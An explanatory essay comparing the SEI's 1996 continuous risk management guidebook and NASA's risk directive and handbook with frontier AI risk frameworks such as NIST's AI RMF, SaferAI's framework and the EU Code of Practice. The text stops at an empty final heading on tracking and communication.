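# NASA and SEI continuous risk management as a model for AI development

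## The 1996 guidebook and its six functions

In continuous risk management (CRM), the people working on a project keep identifying, analyzing, planning for, tracking, controlling and communicating its risks until the project ends. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Carnegie Mellon University research center sponsored by the US Department of Defense, developed CRM for software projects in the first half of the 1990s. The *Continuous Risk Management Guidebook* (Dorofee, Walker and colleagues, 1996) describes the method in full, and NASA later made its own version of CRM mandatory.

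Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar task. They must decide during development which dangers deserve money and delay. Many publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the field remains voluntary. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature stage by stage and found that frontier practice is often poorly aligned with established risk management and may undermine it. CRM is a convenient comparison because it is an established practice that its creators documented in detail, including the blank forms.

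The SEI began studying risk management in January 1990. In 1992 it formed a project with two parts, one on risks that customers and suppliers manage jointly and one on continuous practice. Dorofee and five colleagues first drafted a single book on both, decided it was too much and too confusing for their audience, and finished the half on continuous practice first. Their material came largely from defense work. A Navy program office sponsored the guidebook, contractors such as Loral and AlliedSignal helped test the methods, and a reviewer from NASA's Langley Research Center commented on the text.

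Higuera and Haimes (1996), in *Software Risk Management*, explained why the SEI thought software projects needed continuous risk management. Only a few programs managed risk systematically, and even their efforts tended to be ad hoc, undocumented and incomplete. Many managers who believed they were managing risk were managing cost and schedule instead. The SEI also offered help with fixing these problems, which is a reason to give its assessment somewhat less weight.

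### What counts as a risk

The SEI took its definition of risk, "the possibility of suffering loss", from Webster's dictionary. Dorofee and colleagues explain that for a development project, the loss could be a worse product, higher costs, late completion or failure. The loss must also be uncertain. A team faces a risk if it has a hard deadline and almost no experience of the programming method it has just adopted. If a flight control system already becomes unstable during integration testing, they call this a problem because the event is certain.

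This definition centers on the project. It covers harm to a bystander mainly when that harm also affects the project, as a defective product, a cost or a delay. Ziosi and colleagues, writing about frontier AI, give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

The word "continuous" contrasts CRM with a habit the SEI saw in some projects, where staff assess risks once during initial planning, deal with the major ones and never look at the list again. One of the excuses Dorofee and colleagues collected for not managing risk was that the project had already done an assessment at the beginning: "Once is enough!" Under CRM, staff track each risk until someone resolves it or it becomes a problem, and they never stop looking for new ones.

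The method has seven principles, which a project is supposed to keep even if it changes every form and meeting. Dorofee and colleagues treat open communication as the core principle because they think the people who work on a project every day are best able to find its risks. They propose judging a project's response to a concern by whether it will encourage people to raise more. Three principles govern how a project looks at risk: a forward-looking view, a shared vision of the product, and a global perspective that puts the whole system above the interests of one group. The other three govern daily habits: integrated management, which puts risk on the agenda of ordinary meetings; teamwork; and continuous process, which means there is no "risk management season". Dorofee and colleagues concede that the principles' effectiveness is difficult to measure, though they think the absence of a principle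 is easy to detect, a claim that would be hard to disprove.

### Identify

Dorofee and colleagues follow one risk from discovery to closure on a fictional project called ABC, a composite of SEI's work with clients. In February 1996, a software engineer named Smith reads in the company's file of lessons learned that an earlier project, LMN, had a lot of trouble with its schedule for integration testing, when engineers test the parts of a system together. ABC's planners had based their schedule on LMN's.

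The Identify function takes Smith's unease and project data such as schedules and budgets as inputs. It produces a risk statement, a note of context, and an entry on the project's list of risks. A risk statement gives a condition that exists now and a consequence it may lead to. In the guidebook's example, programmers must write a user interface in X Windows, a graphics system that nobody on the team knows, so the code may be late and inefficient. "There is risk in the schedule" is not an adequate risk statement because it names no condition. Dorofee and colleagues insist on the condition because it gives planners something to change, while the consequence helps them judge how much effort the change is worth.

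Smith writes that the time and resources set aside at the test facility may be inaccurate, and that delays and insufficient testing could lead to a defective product. This statement falls a little short of the guidebook's own standard, because the established fact, that the estimates came from LMN, appears only in the context note. The risk gets a number, ABC104. Smith reported the risk voluntarily, but projects can also identify risks through brainstorming, compulsory periodic reports, or interviews that follow a standard list of questions about software development.

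### Analyze

The Analyze function turns the risk statement and its context into information a manager can act on. People estimate the loss's impact, probability and timeframe, then group related risks, merge duplicates and rank the risks that remain. The timeframe is the period in which someone has to act, which may come long before the loss. Smith rates ABC104 high on both impact and probability. He calls the timeframe near because rescheduling the test facility takes a long time.

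Impact and probability combine into risk exposure, for which Dorofee and colleagues use a formula from the software engineer Barry Boehm:

RE = Prob(UO) × Loss(UO)

UO stands for "unsatisfactory outcome". A 20 percent chance of losing $500,000, for example, is an exposure of $100,000. The multiplication is sound when the probability and loss are both real quantities. Most projects have only words, such as "critical" or "probable", and people are tempted to assign numbers to those words and multiply them anyway.

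The guidebook's example uses a grid from a 1988 Air Force pamphlet, with four levels of impact and four of probability, each numbered from 1 to 4. Multiplying the two numbers gives 12 for a risk that is critical (3) and frequent (4), and 6 for one that is critical (3) and improbable (2). Dorofee and colleagues warn against concluding that the first risk is twice the second, because the numbers only show the order of the levels. If "frequent" meant a 60 percent chance and "improbable" 2 percent, the first risk would be thirty times the second. The products also don't match the grid's own labels, since three cells score 4 but are labeled "none", "low" and "moderate".

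### The argument over risk matrices

A grid of this kind is called a risk matrix, and its critics go further than the guidebook's warning by objecting to the ranking too. In an invented example, a catastrophic but improbable risk with a 5 percent chance of a $100 million loss has an exposure of $5 million. A critical and probable risk with a 30 percent chance of a $5 million loss has an exposure of $1.5 million. The two score 8 and 9 respectively on the Air Force grid, so the smaller risk ranks higher.

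Tony Cox's article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" makes the general case against risk matrices. Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, summarizes its objections. One is that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10 percent. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains for project managers that when probability falls as impact rises, a matrix ranks risks worse than a random ordering would. This pattern is quite common because many situations mix likely small losses with unlikely large ones. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

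In reply, Talbot grants that matrices have many limitations but values them for keeping a workshop on track and prompting discussion, which is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". Talbot separately answers people who read Cox as condemning matrices altogether, pointing out that Cox asked only that people use them "with caution" and explain the judgments inside them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists a quick sense of the most significant issues as one advantage of a matrix.

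There is little evidence on whether risk matrices help people understand risk, considering how popular they are. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which a matrix was not always better than plain text. Labels that reflected the uneven steps between levels improved comprehension.

The defenders make a case for using a matrix to start a discussion, but they don't answer Cox's arithmetic, and the harm grows as a project relies more on the matrix to make decisions. In the guidebook's example, the matrix settles only part of the ranking. Each team sends its most important risks to a monthly meeting: 12 from hardware, 12 from software, 4 from quality assurance, 2 from configuration management (the people who control versions), 5 from personnel and training, and 6 from testing. These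 41 risks are more than the project can afford to mitigate, so the project manager and the technical leads rerank them and keep the top 15. Only those 15 can draw on major project funds, though teams may spend small sums of their own on the rest. Dorofee and colleagues list voting and cost-benefit analysis as the methods for this meeting, and ABC104 enters its project's top list by vote, in fifth place.

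One rule in the same example does let the matrix's weakness affect the budget. A new risk goes onto the top list only if its probability and impact are high and its timeframe is near. All other new risks start on the lower list, which the project reviews monthly instead of weekly. An unlikely catastrophe would start there, although elsewhere the same authors advise dealing early with any risk of extremely significant impact.

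### Plan

Planning begins with deciding who owns the risk. Whoever reviews it can keep it, delegate it to someone below while remaining accountable, or transfer both the risk and accountability for it to a manager higher up or to another group. A transfer counts only if the recipient accepts it. Smith's team proposes to transfer risk ABC104 to the integration and test group, and at the monthly meeting it is assigned to that group's manager, Jones.

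The owner then works through a short flowchart that Dorofee and colleagues provide, and its result is the risk's disposition:

- If the owner doesn't know enough about the risk, the answer is to research it.
- If the project could live with the loss, the owner accepts the risk, records why, and usually closes it.
- If the loss is unacceptable and someone can act, the owner mitigates, by lowering the impact or the probability or by shifting the date by which action is due.
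- If the loss is unacceptable but no reasonable action exists or is needed yet, the owner watches.

Jones starts with research and goes to see LMN's former manager. LMN caused part of its own trouble by sending too many modules into integration with errors still in them, and Jones thinks ABC's quality processes are better than that. But LMN also lost much of its booked time at the test facility to a botched upgrade, which is still going on. Too many unknowns are outside Jones's control to accept or watch the risk, so Jones chooses to mitigate it.

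Jones and two senior testers list seven possible actions and pick four, each with a deadline: find out the state of the upgrade by March 11, revise the test estimates by April 15, check on quality assurance and configuration management by May 1, and resubmit the facility bookings by June 20. A fifth action becomes the contingency plan. If accurate estimates prove impossible, or the facility rejects the new schedule, ABC will ask its customer for a delay half as large, in percentage terms, as LMN's. That figure is based on a guess that the other half of LMN's delay came from faults ABC doesn't share.

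As a rule of thumb, Dorofee and colleagues suggest spending at most a tenth of what a risk would cost if it became a problem, so no more than $100 to mitigate a possible $1,000 loss. Oddly, the rule leaves out probability, which is part of the exposure formula given shortly before. If the $1,000 loss has a 5 percent chance of happening, the exposure is $50, and spending the permitted $100 is too much even if it eliminates the risk.

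### Track and control

Once a plan exists, its owner collects data on the risk and on the plan's progress, then compiles and reports them. In the Control function, the person accountable for the risk uses the report to decide what to do next. An indicator is a measurement, or several combined, that shows how a risk is developing. A trigger is the value of an indicator at which someone may have to act.

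Dorofee and colleagues' clearest example is a project that cut its simulation of display performance to save money. With 20 percent of the display code in place, updating the sensor displays already takes 30 percent of the time available for each frame, a ratio of 1.5. Staff will carry out the contingency plan if the ratio exceeds a trigger of 0.75 when the code is 45 percent complete. That limit is about 34 percent of the frame, so the next quarter of the code may add only about four points to the 30 percent already used. The trigger leaves very little slack, but staff check it while more than half the code is still unwritten, when they have time to change course.

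In the Control function, the project chooses among four decisions, which the guidebook illustrates with a project that has to train its developers on a new compiler. If all the developers have been trained three months into coding and no newcomers are due, the project closes the risk. If 95 percent have been trained but 27 more developers will arrive within two months, it continues with the plan and keeps tracking the risk. If the project is 35 percent short of trained people, the manager may either ask for a new plan or invoke the contingency plan and pay for a short, expensive course on site. The right choice between these two depends partly on whether a contingency plan exists, and Dorofee and colleagues say that staff must ultimately rely on experience and knowledge.

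ABC104 becomes more serious before it is resolved. On March 12 a tester reports that the facility manager ordered the wrong version of a program the upgrade needs, and that corporate headquarters has since frozen software purchases. By April 19 Jones has estimates he trusts, but under them integration testing starts two months later and takes nearly twice as long, and the risk rises to second place. By early May, overtime and staffing changes have absorbed the delay, and Jones has found an uninstalled copy of the missing program at another of the company's test facilities. At the end of June the program is running and the facility has approved the new bookings. The risk's probability is now low but its impact is still high, so Jones moves it down to the watch list. He closes it on September 12, after integration testing ends successfully.

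The fictional project manager estimates that dealing with ABC104 saved at least 10 percent of the project's budget, or $250,000, compared with the 1 percent spent on risk management. These figures come from a teaching story and are not evidence about real projects.

### Communicate

Communication is part of all the other functions, but Dorofee and colleagues give it a chapter of its own because they expect it to fail. Risk involves probability and bad news, which people seldom discuss well. The person who spots a risk also usually has to report it to someone more senior who has the authority to deal with it.

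The guidebook describes several barriers to communicating risks. A manager who refuses to hear about a problem without a solution won't learn about problems that staff can't solve. Under "shoot the messenger", the person who raises a concern is punished, sometimes only by having to find the information he or she came to ask for. In "liar's poker", a team member who foresees trouble keeps quiet and waits for someone else to fail first. The remedies are mostly up to managers, who should stop using risk reports to assign blame, show staff what happened to the risks they raised, and reward people for raising them. In the ABC story, the site manager congratulates the project publicly and nominates Smith and Jones for year-end bonuses.

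Risk information is supposed to move freely between all levels inside the example project, but the project tells the customer about selected risks from the top list, those that could change the budget, the schedule or the quality of what the customer receives. It normally doesn't report risks it could absorb without the customer seeing any effect.

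## What NASA added: requirements, thresholds and named decision makers

By 2001 a procedure at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used the guidebook's six functions, and an agency-wide directive on risk management, NPR 8000.4, dates from April 2002. NASA employees must follow NASA Procedural Requirements (NPRs), as must contractors to the extent their contracts require. Revision A, NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2008), paired CRM with risk-informed decision making (RIDM), a process for comparing alternatives and their risks before choosing one. Revision B followed in 2017 and revision C, NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), in April 2022. Revision C expires in April 2027, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists it as the current version. NASA departs furthest from the guidebook in revision C's four sections on accepting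 risk, a subject that had no separate section in the 2008 text.

NASA also publishes a non-binding handbook that explains how to carry out the directive. Version 2.0 is the first update since 2011, according to NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025). *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of the earlier principles but gives more attention to total risk, deliberate attacks and risks that nobody has identified. NASA projects used to rate risks on a standard five-by-five risk matrix. Under version 2.0, the rating depends on how much risk the leaders will tolerate for the particular objective, and a matrix is only one way to display a result that analysts have already worked out. This addresses much of the criticism of matrices when the analysts have real probabilities. But NASA still lets projects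 define categories of likelihood and severity, and a project that has only categories will run into the same ranking errors as before.

### Choosing a plan and setting the baseline

In the guidebook's story, ABC's planners had already based their schedule on LMN's when Smith noticed the danger. RIDM is supposed to make a project consider risk before it commits to choices like that one.

The process begins with managers stating their objectives, choosing performance measures (such as a rocket's thrust, the cost, or the probability of losing the crew) and listing the alternatives. Analysts then assess the risks of each alternative against all the measures. Finally, the decision makers deliberate, select an alternative, accept its risk, and record their reasons and the pros and cons of the options they rejected. The performance values that led them to choose it define the baseline performance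 requirements, which are the agreed levels of safety, technical performance, security, cost and schedule. CRM then manages the risk of falling short of these requirements.

NASA calls the process "risk-informed" because decision makers don't rely on the numbers alone. In deliberation, they can also consider things the models leave out, such as aspects of a system's past performance. Dezfuli and colleagues write that the managers who set the requirements must consider the RIDM analysis but needn't base the requirements on it. So the baseline is partly a management judgment, and a weak one limits how much protection CRM can provide.

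In one of NASA's examples, the leaders of a project to build a new launch vehicle want 99 percent confidence that it can lift more than 90 metric tons and 90 percent confidence that it will be more than 99 percent reliable. They therefore accept a 10 percent chance of missing the reliability target. They would settle for 98 percent reliability if the vehicle could lift more than 100 tons. If it used environmentally friendly propulsion, they would accept only 50 percent confidence in the original reliability target. A vehicle that misses that target might still be 98 percent reliable, so an even chance of missing it doesn't mean an even chance of a failed launch. Accepting 50 percent confidence is still a large concession, and the exercise is useful because the leaders have to write it down before the project is struggling and its team asks for it.

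### Risk as a shortfall

NASA defines risk as "the potential for shortfalls" in achieving explicitly stated objectives. This is more precise than the SEI's dictionary definition, but it still depends on what the project sets out to do. NASA's idea of safety includes the public, the workforce, the environment and valuable equipment, so harm to a bystander counts. An organization that adopted the definition without a similar safety objective could leave out harm to bystanders and still apply the definition correctly.

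NASA describes a risk with three components: a scenario that leads to worse performance, the likelihood of that scenario, and the severity of its consequences. NASA keeps likelihood and severity separate instead of multiplying them into a single risk exposure, so a manager can tell a small chance of losing a crew from a large chance of a short delay. It also asks for the uncertainty in the estimates.

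NASA's written risk statement has four parts, compared with the guidebook's two: a current condition, a possible departure from the baseline plan, the asset the departure would affect, and the consequence. The statement for ABC104 might read that ABC's planners took their estimates from a project that ran late (condition), so integration testing may overrun its booking (departure), which would disrupt the test schedule (asset) and could lead to a defective product (consequence). Smith had left the source of the estimates in the context note, and the four-part form would have made it harder to omit from the statement.

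Dezfuli and colleagues add a fifth part to the risk statement, the objective under threat. They also tell staff to describe the consequence as if nobody will respond to the risk. An engineer who fears that a component will be too heavy should record the excess weight, even if everyone expects a redesign that would fix the weight at extra cost. Recording the extra cost instead would mean assuming a solution before anyone had compared the options.

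### When a decision moves up a level

NASA's directive illustrates its thresholds with a science module that must weigh no more than 50 kg. A lighter module would be better, and the plan has no room for a much heavier one. The risk consists of the scenarios in which the module exceeds 50 kg, the likelihood of each and the size of the excess. The team building the module and the organization that ordered it agree in advance on a threshold, such as a certain probability of exceeding 50 kg.

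NASA does not specify that probability. Suppose the two sides agree on 10 percent. While the team's estimate is 6 percent, the team can manage the risk however it likes. If a design change raises the estimate to 12 percent, the team has to report the risk or elevate the decision, which means passing it to the organization above. A team also elevates a decision when it lacks the money or authority to deal with a risk. Decisions normally move up one level at a time.

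Managers at the higher level reassess the risk against their own requirements. An extra 3 kg might ruin the module team's plan but fit within the spacecraft's spare capacity. The managers may also have a bigger budget, or the power to take weight from another team's allowance. Staff used the guidebook's triggers to decide when to act on a risk, whereas NASA's thresholds can also change who makes the decision. Because the two sides negotiate the thresholds beforehand, a team has less room to argue later that its problem isn't serious enough to mention.

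### Accepting a risk

NASA keeps the guidebook's four responses to a risk (research, accept, mitigate and watch) and adds "close" and "elevate" to its list of dispositions. NASA's directive allows only one disposition per risk at a time, whereas Dezfuli and colleagues recommend combinations in the handbook, such as researching a very uncertain risk while also mitigating it. The directive is binding, but the handbook's advice seems more practical.

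The two methods differ most on acceptance. The guidebook's risk owners usually close a risk once they accept it, but NASA's rules require someone to keep checking whether the reasons for accepting it still hold. The record must include the rationale, the assumptions behind it, the criteria the manager applied, and how often staff will review the assumptions. For example, if a manager accepts a risk because a part will only operate in mild temperatures, a change in the mission's route should prompt a review of that decision. The handbook is looser here too, since it doesn't require accepted risks to be tracked.

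Risks to safety, mission success (which for NASA means technical performance) or security need more:

- **A named manager.** One person signs for the decision and is accountable for it, even if a committee discussed it. The signature covers the technical case, the assumptions and the evaluation of total risk.
- **The Technical Authority.** This official, who is separate from the project manager, must judge whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable.
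- **Consent for the people exposed.** An official spokesperson for the astronauts or pilots, and their chain of supervisors, must formally agree on their behalf.

A Technical Authority who disagrees with a manager's decision to accept a risk must take it to the next level of management through NASA's formal dissent process. If the Technical Authority agrees, the manager still has to report the acceptance one level up. For safety risks, the justification must include a finding that NASA has done everything practical to eliminate or reduce the danger. NASA doesn't want the full procedure for every minor risk, and lets managers deal with risks as a group where that makes sense.

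All of these checks are internal to NASA. The check on risks to the general public is probably the weakest, because NASA's Administrator consents on the public's behalf while also running the agency that wants to fly the mission. Still, the rules make it hard for NASA to take a serious risk that nobody has agreed to.

### Acceptance under other names

Defining risk as a shortfall against a requirement creates a loophole. If the science module is likely to weigh 53 kg, its builders can remove the risk on paper by raising the limit to 55 kg, without making the module any lighter.

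NASA calls a formal change to a requirement rebaselining. The team has to negotiate the change with the level above and document it, and changing one requirement may force changes to others. When the change affects safety or mission success, NASA treats it as a decision to accept risk and requires the same signatures and justification as for any other such decision, even if nobody has entered the risk in the database as "accepted". The same applies to a waiver, which excuses a project from a requirement without changing it.

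A project's risk management plan lists the tests that the team has promised to carry out as evidence that the system will meet its requirements. If the team cancels one of these tests, NASA treats the cancellation as a proposal to rebaseline or waive a requirement, because dropping a flight test, for example, leaves NASA with less reason to believe that the hardware is safe, even though the hardware itself is no more dangerous. This is one of the most useful rules in the directive, because a late project may well be tempted to save time on testing, and cutting a test can look like an ordinary scheduling decision.

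A decision to continue past a major milestone also accepts the risk that has built up by then. NASA recognizes that people can accept risk without meaning to, for instance by deciding not to investigate a concern after a first rough look. The rules can't do much about that case, because people can't sign for a risk they don't realize they are accepting.

### Adding the risks together

Even careful decisions about individual risks can add up to a bad result. Suppose that a project accepts ten independent risks, each with a 1 percent chance of destroying the spacecraft. Dezfuli and colleagues give the standard formula for the chance that at least one of them occurs:

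P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a project has ten independent risks of 1 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. With fifty such risks, it is nearly 40 percent. If the project's rule let a manager accept any risk below 2 percent, the manager could accept all of them.

The formula assumes the risks are independent. If all ten always occurred together, perhaps because they had the same cause, the total would be 1 percent. If no two could occur together, it would be 10 percent. So for small risks like these, assuming independence gives an answer close to the worst case.

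NASA calls the total risk to one objective the aggregate risk. For a crewed vehicle, managers may need the overall probability of losing the crew as well as a list of separate dangers. NASA therefore allows a manager to accept a risk that meets the acceptance criterion, but doesn't treat that risk as automatically acceptable. Staff must also track the combined effect of the risks they have already accepted. Some totals are impractical to calculate, so each unit has to record in its plan which ones it will try to calculate. Cost overruns are harder to combine than the ten risks above because they differ in size and add to one another, so analysts may need to simulate the project many times.

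A total also covers only the risks somebody has identified. Dezfuli and colleagues warn that an estimate based on known scenarios alone is "systematically non-conservative", meaning it tends to be too low. They suggest using warning signs that have accompanied past failures, such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure, to estimate how much to add for unidentified risks. They admit that the data behind these correlations can be widely scattered. The approach also relies on past experience, so it helps least with new kinds of missions, where people are most likely to have missed something.

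### Deliberate threats

A component may fail at a fairly steady rate, but an attacker's behavior can change with politics or the outbreak of a war. In an appendix to the directive, NASA splits the likelihood of a scenario into two parts:

Likelihood = P(IC) × P(IE | IC)

IC is the initiating condition, in this case the presence of an attacker, and IE is the impact event, such as a security breach. The second term is the conditional likelihood, the probability of a breach given that an attacker is present. If analysts can't estimate the first term confidently, NASA recommends setting it to 1 and estimating only the second.

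NASA gives the example of a network with a 50 percent chance of letting an intruder reach sensitive data if someone sends phishing emails to its users. NASA would call this a high potential vulnerability, whether or not anyone is planning such an attack. Engineers can also use the figure to compare defenses. If a new login system cut the chance to 10 percent, the 40-point drop would measure how well the system works.

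Analysts can't rank different threats by conditional likelihood alone, because it leaves out how likely each attack is to be tried. An attack that hackers try every day with a 10 percent chance of success is more urgent than one with a 50 percent chance that nobody is likely to try, yet its conditional likelihood is lower. NASA suggests also rating threats by relevance, using regularly updated information from intelligence agencies. Analysts can use those ratings as weights in a rough substitute for aggregate risk. This brings back some of the guesswork about attackers that the method was meant to avoid, but keeps it separate from the engineering estimate. Analysts must also judge probability when they decide which threats are credible enough to assume.

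### Smaller missions

All of this would be a lot of paperwork for a CubeSat, a small and relatively cheap satellite, so NASA uses a graded approach, matching the amount of analysis to the stakes and complexity of the decision. Dezfuli and colleagues sort activities into classes from A+ down to D. The top class requires probabilistic models of safety, technical performance, security, cost and schedule. In class D, simple or qualitative models are enough if they show that the mission won't harm other assets. Analysts there look mainly for risks to safety and to more valuable systems that the mission interacts with.

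Managers of low-cost missions can also save their formal risk acceptance decisions for milestone and flight readiness reviews, instead of making them each time a risk comes up. NASA excludes risks to its personnel and the public from this concession, since a mission's low cost doesn't justify taking more chances with people's safety.

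## How AI risk management cites or repeats the cycle

AI developers and standards bodies now use cycles that closely resemble CRM, but there is almost no evidence that they got them from the SEI or NASA. No known frontier safety framework cites the 1996 guidebook or NPR 8000.4, and the same seems to be true of the International AI Safety Reports and the main AI risk standards. The name "continuous risk management" hasn't been adopted either, although many of these documents call for risk management to be continuous.

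AI researchers usually credit the idea of continuous risk management to newer or more general sources than NASA and the SEI. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating an AI system's risk continually from its behavior, credits it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the EU's AI Act and two international standards for AI. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, in its references, and Ziosi and colleagues organized their review around that standard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists aviation's rules for safety management and a UK defense standard.

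AI companies cited even less. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the companies' early frameworks generally didn't build on the risk management literature or refer to it. The lack of citations to the guidebook is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered CRM and rejected it.

### What AI researchers cite NASA for

Work on AI risk does cite NASA, sometimes for its failures. *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 Challenger disaster to argue that managing risk requires understanding how systems fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites Diane Vaughan's book on the decision to launch Challenger and NASA's web page on safety culture. None of these citations involves the steps of continuous risk management.

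AI risk management also borrows a more technical method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) cite NASA publications for the method's history in aerospace, where it gained prominence during the Apollo program. In their version, assessors start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how these could lead to harm in society, and record their evidence and assumptions. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because AI has no long record of failures and engineers can't easily divide a model into parts with known failure rates.

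NASA's handbook requires probabilistic models for its most important missions, so the use of these models in AI risk management shares an origin with NASA's practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the same tradition to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. But probabilistic risk assessment mainly helps identify and analyze risks. Wisakanto and colleagues' method ends in a report card for decision makers, and someone else has to choose a response and check whether it works.

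*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) borrows from NASA's risk management in the most detail. It reproduces a likelihood scale and a risk matrix from S3001, NASA's 2017 guidelines for risk management. The scale rates a likelihood above 80 percent as "near certainty" and one below 20 percent as "not likely". A one-in-six chance of disaster gets the same rating as a one-in-a-million chance, so the scale would be a poor choice for rare catastrophes. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) also lists S3001 in its references. Both papers concern aerospace systems, and S3001 is a separate document from NPR 8000.4.

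*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) deals more directly with frontier models. It cites NASA's handbook on system safety, along with documents on acceptable risk in shipping and air traffic control. That handbook is also separate from the directive.

### What the SEI and NASA recommend for AI

The SEI had an obvious opportunity to recommend CRM for AI in 2021, when NIST asked for advice on the AI risk framework it was planning, including which existing methods to consider. The SEI's response, *COMMENTS ON NIST AI RMF RFI* (Dzombak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021), recommended OCTAVE FORTE, a newer SEI method for managing risk across a whole organization, and listed ethics checklists and ways of documenting data and models. It also suggested presenting the framework as a continuous learning process, citing a theory of experiential learning, but did not mention CRM or the guidebook anywhere.

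Dzombak and colleagues don't explain the omission, but they point out that risk analysts in traditional engineering have a model of the system to work with, whereas an AI system's structure and state both keep changing. The SEI may have thought CRM unsuitable for AI, or it may have preferred its newer products. Either way, its advice is the best evidence against the idea that NIST's framework derives directly from the guidebook, since the SEI was best placed to connect the two and didn't.

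NASA connects AI to its risk management cycle administratively. The charter of NASA's AI Strategy Board requires it to integrate its reviews of AI uses that affect safety or people's rights with "the NASA risk management process". An older edition of NASA's software handbook says projects handle software risk under NPR 8000.4 "to the extent possible", so an AI component in a NASA project presumably goes through the cycle like other software. But NASA's AI-specific guidance, such as *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026), concentrates on software assurance, the systematic checking of how people build and use software. NASA's 2021 AI ethics framework drew on the principles of leading AI organizations, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General (2023).

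### Three AI frameworks compared

Without evidence of descent, resemblance can still show which parts of CRM people working on AI have found necessary. Three documents make a useful comparison:

- **NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.** This voluntary US framework dates from 2023, and NIST is revising it. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST took its definition of risk management from ISO 31000.
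- **SaferAI's framework.** Campos and colleagues wrote it for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They name aviation, nuclear power, ISO standards and NIST as sources, as well as a 2005 review of risk management standards by Tzvi Raz and David Hillson. Their reference list has no SEI or NASA publication.
- **The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.** The Code is a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act, from which its obligations derive. The chapter applies to the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues count more than two dozen companies that had signed the Code by December 2025.

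### Identifying and analyzing AI risks

NIST's map function covers most of what the guidebook calls Identify. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organizations describe what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect, including communities and society. They also record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, which the guidebook would leave to Analyze. NIST doesn't prescribe an equivalent of a risk statement, so an organization could map a system's context thoroughly and still write entries as vague as "there is risk in the schedule".

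Campos and colleagues are more specific. They have developers start with risks from the research literature and exclude one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Testers inside and outside the company then look for dangers nobody has listed, a practice called open-ended red teaming. For example, they might find that a model that can read very long inputs can acquire dangerous knowledge from its user that it didn't learn in training. If they find a serious danger, the developer has to redo the analysis. The EU Code also requires developers to search for further risks, but they must consider four in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

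In the analysis step, Campos and colleagues begin with a risk tolerance, the total risk that the developer commits not to exceed. They would prefer regulators to set it, as in aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A developer can divide the tolerance among capabilities and allow a larger share of it for, say, coding ability, which brings a risk of cyberattacks. In effect, the tolerance is a limit on what NASA calls aggregate risk.

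The developer then translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get around them. In Campos and colleagues' invented example, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent.

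By the guidebook's formula, that limit is an exposure of $5 million a year, though stating the two numbers separately, as NASA does, is more informative. Justifying the link between a benchmark score and an amount of real-world damage is harder. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate this link, and admit that current methods can't show rigorously that the safeguards keep risk below the tolerance.

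### Planning and accepting AI risks

NIST's 2021 request for comments gave the options for responding to a risk as avoiding, mitigating, transferring or accepting it. It did not include the guidebook's "research" and "watch", which would be useful for AI because developers often don't know enough about a risk to choose between mitigating and accepting it.

Campos and colleagues leave developers less choice. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold and the matching control indicator has not reached its own, development must stop until it does. They want developers to do most of this planning before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as the release date approaches. In the guidebook's terms, these risks have a near timeframe because developers need to act on them soon.

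Each risk in Campos and colleagues' register has an owner, an action plan, and a risk level before and after mitigation. A chief risk officer challenges the owners but doesn't own any risks, and independent auditors check the whole process. The chief risk officer is the closest counterpart to NASA's Technical Authority, though NASA's rule is stricter because a Technical Authority's objection automatically sends the decision up a level.

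The EU Code also covers how companies allocate responsibility internally. Developers who sign it set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which is an important addition because companies often leave their risk tolerance implicit. However, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so a company can set its own criteria and judge for itself whether its model meets them.

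### Tracking, control and communication

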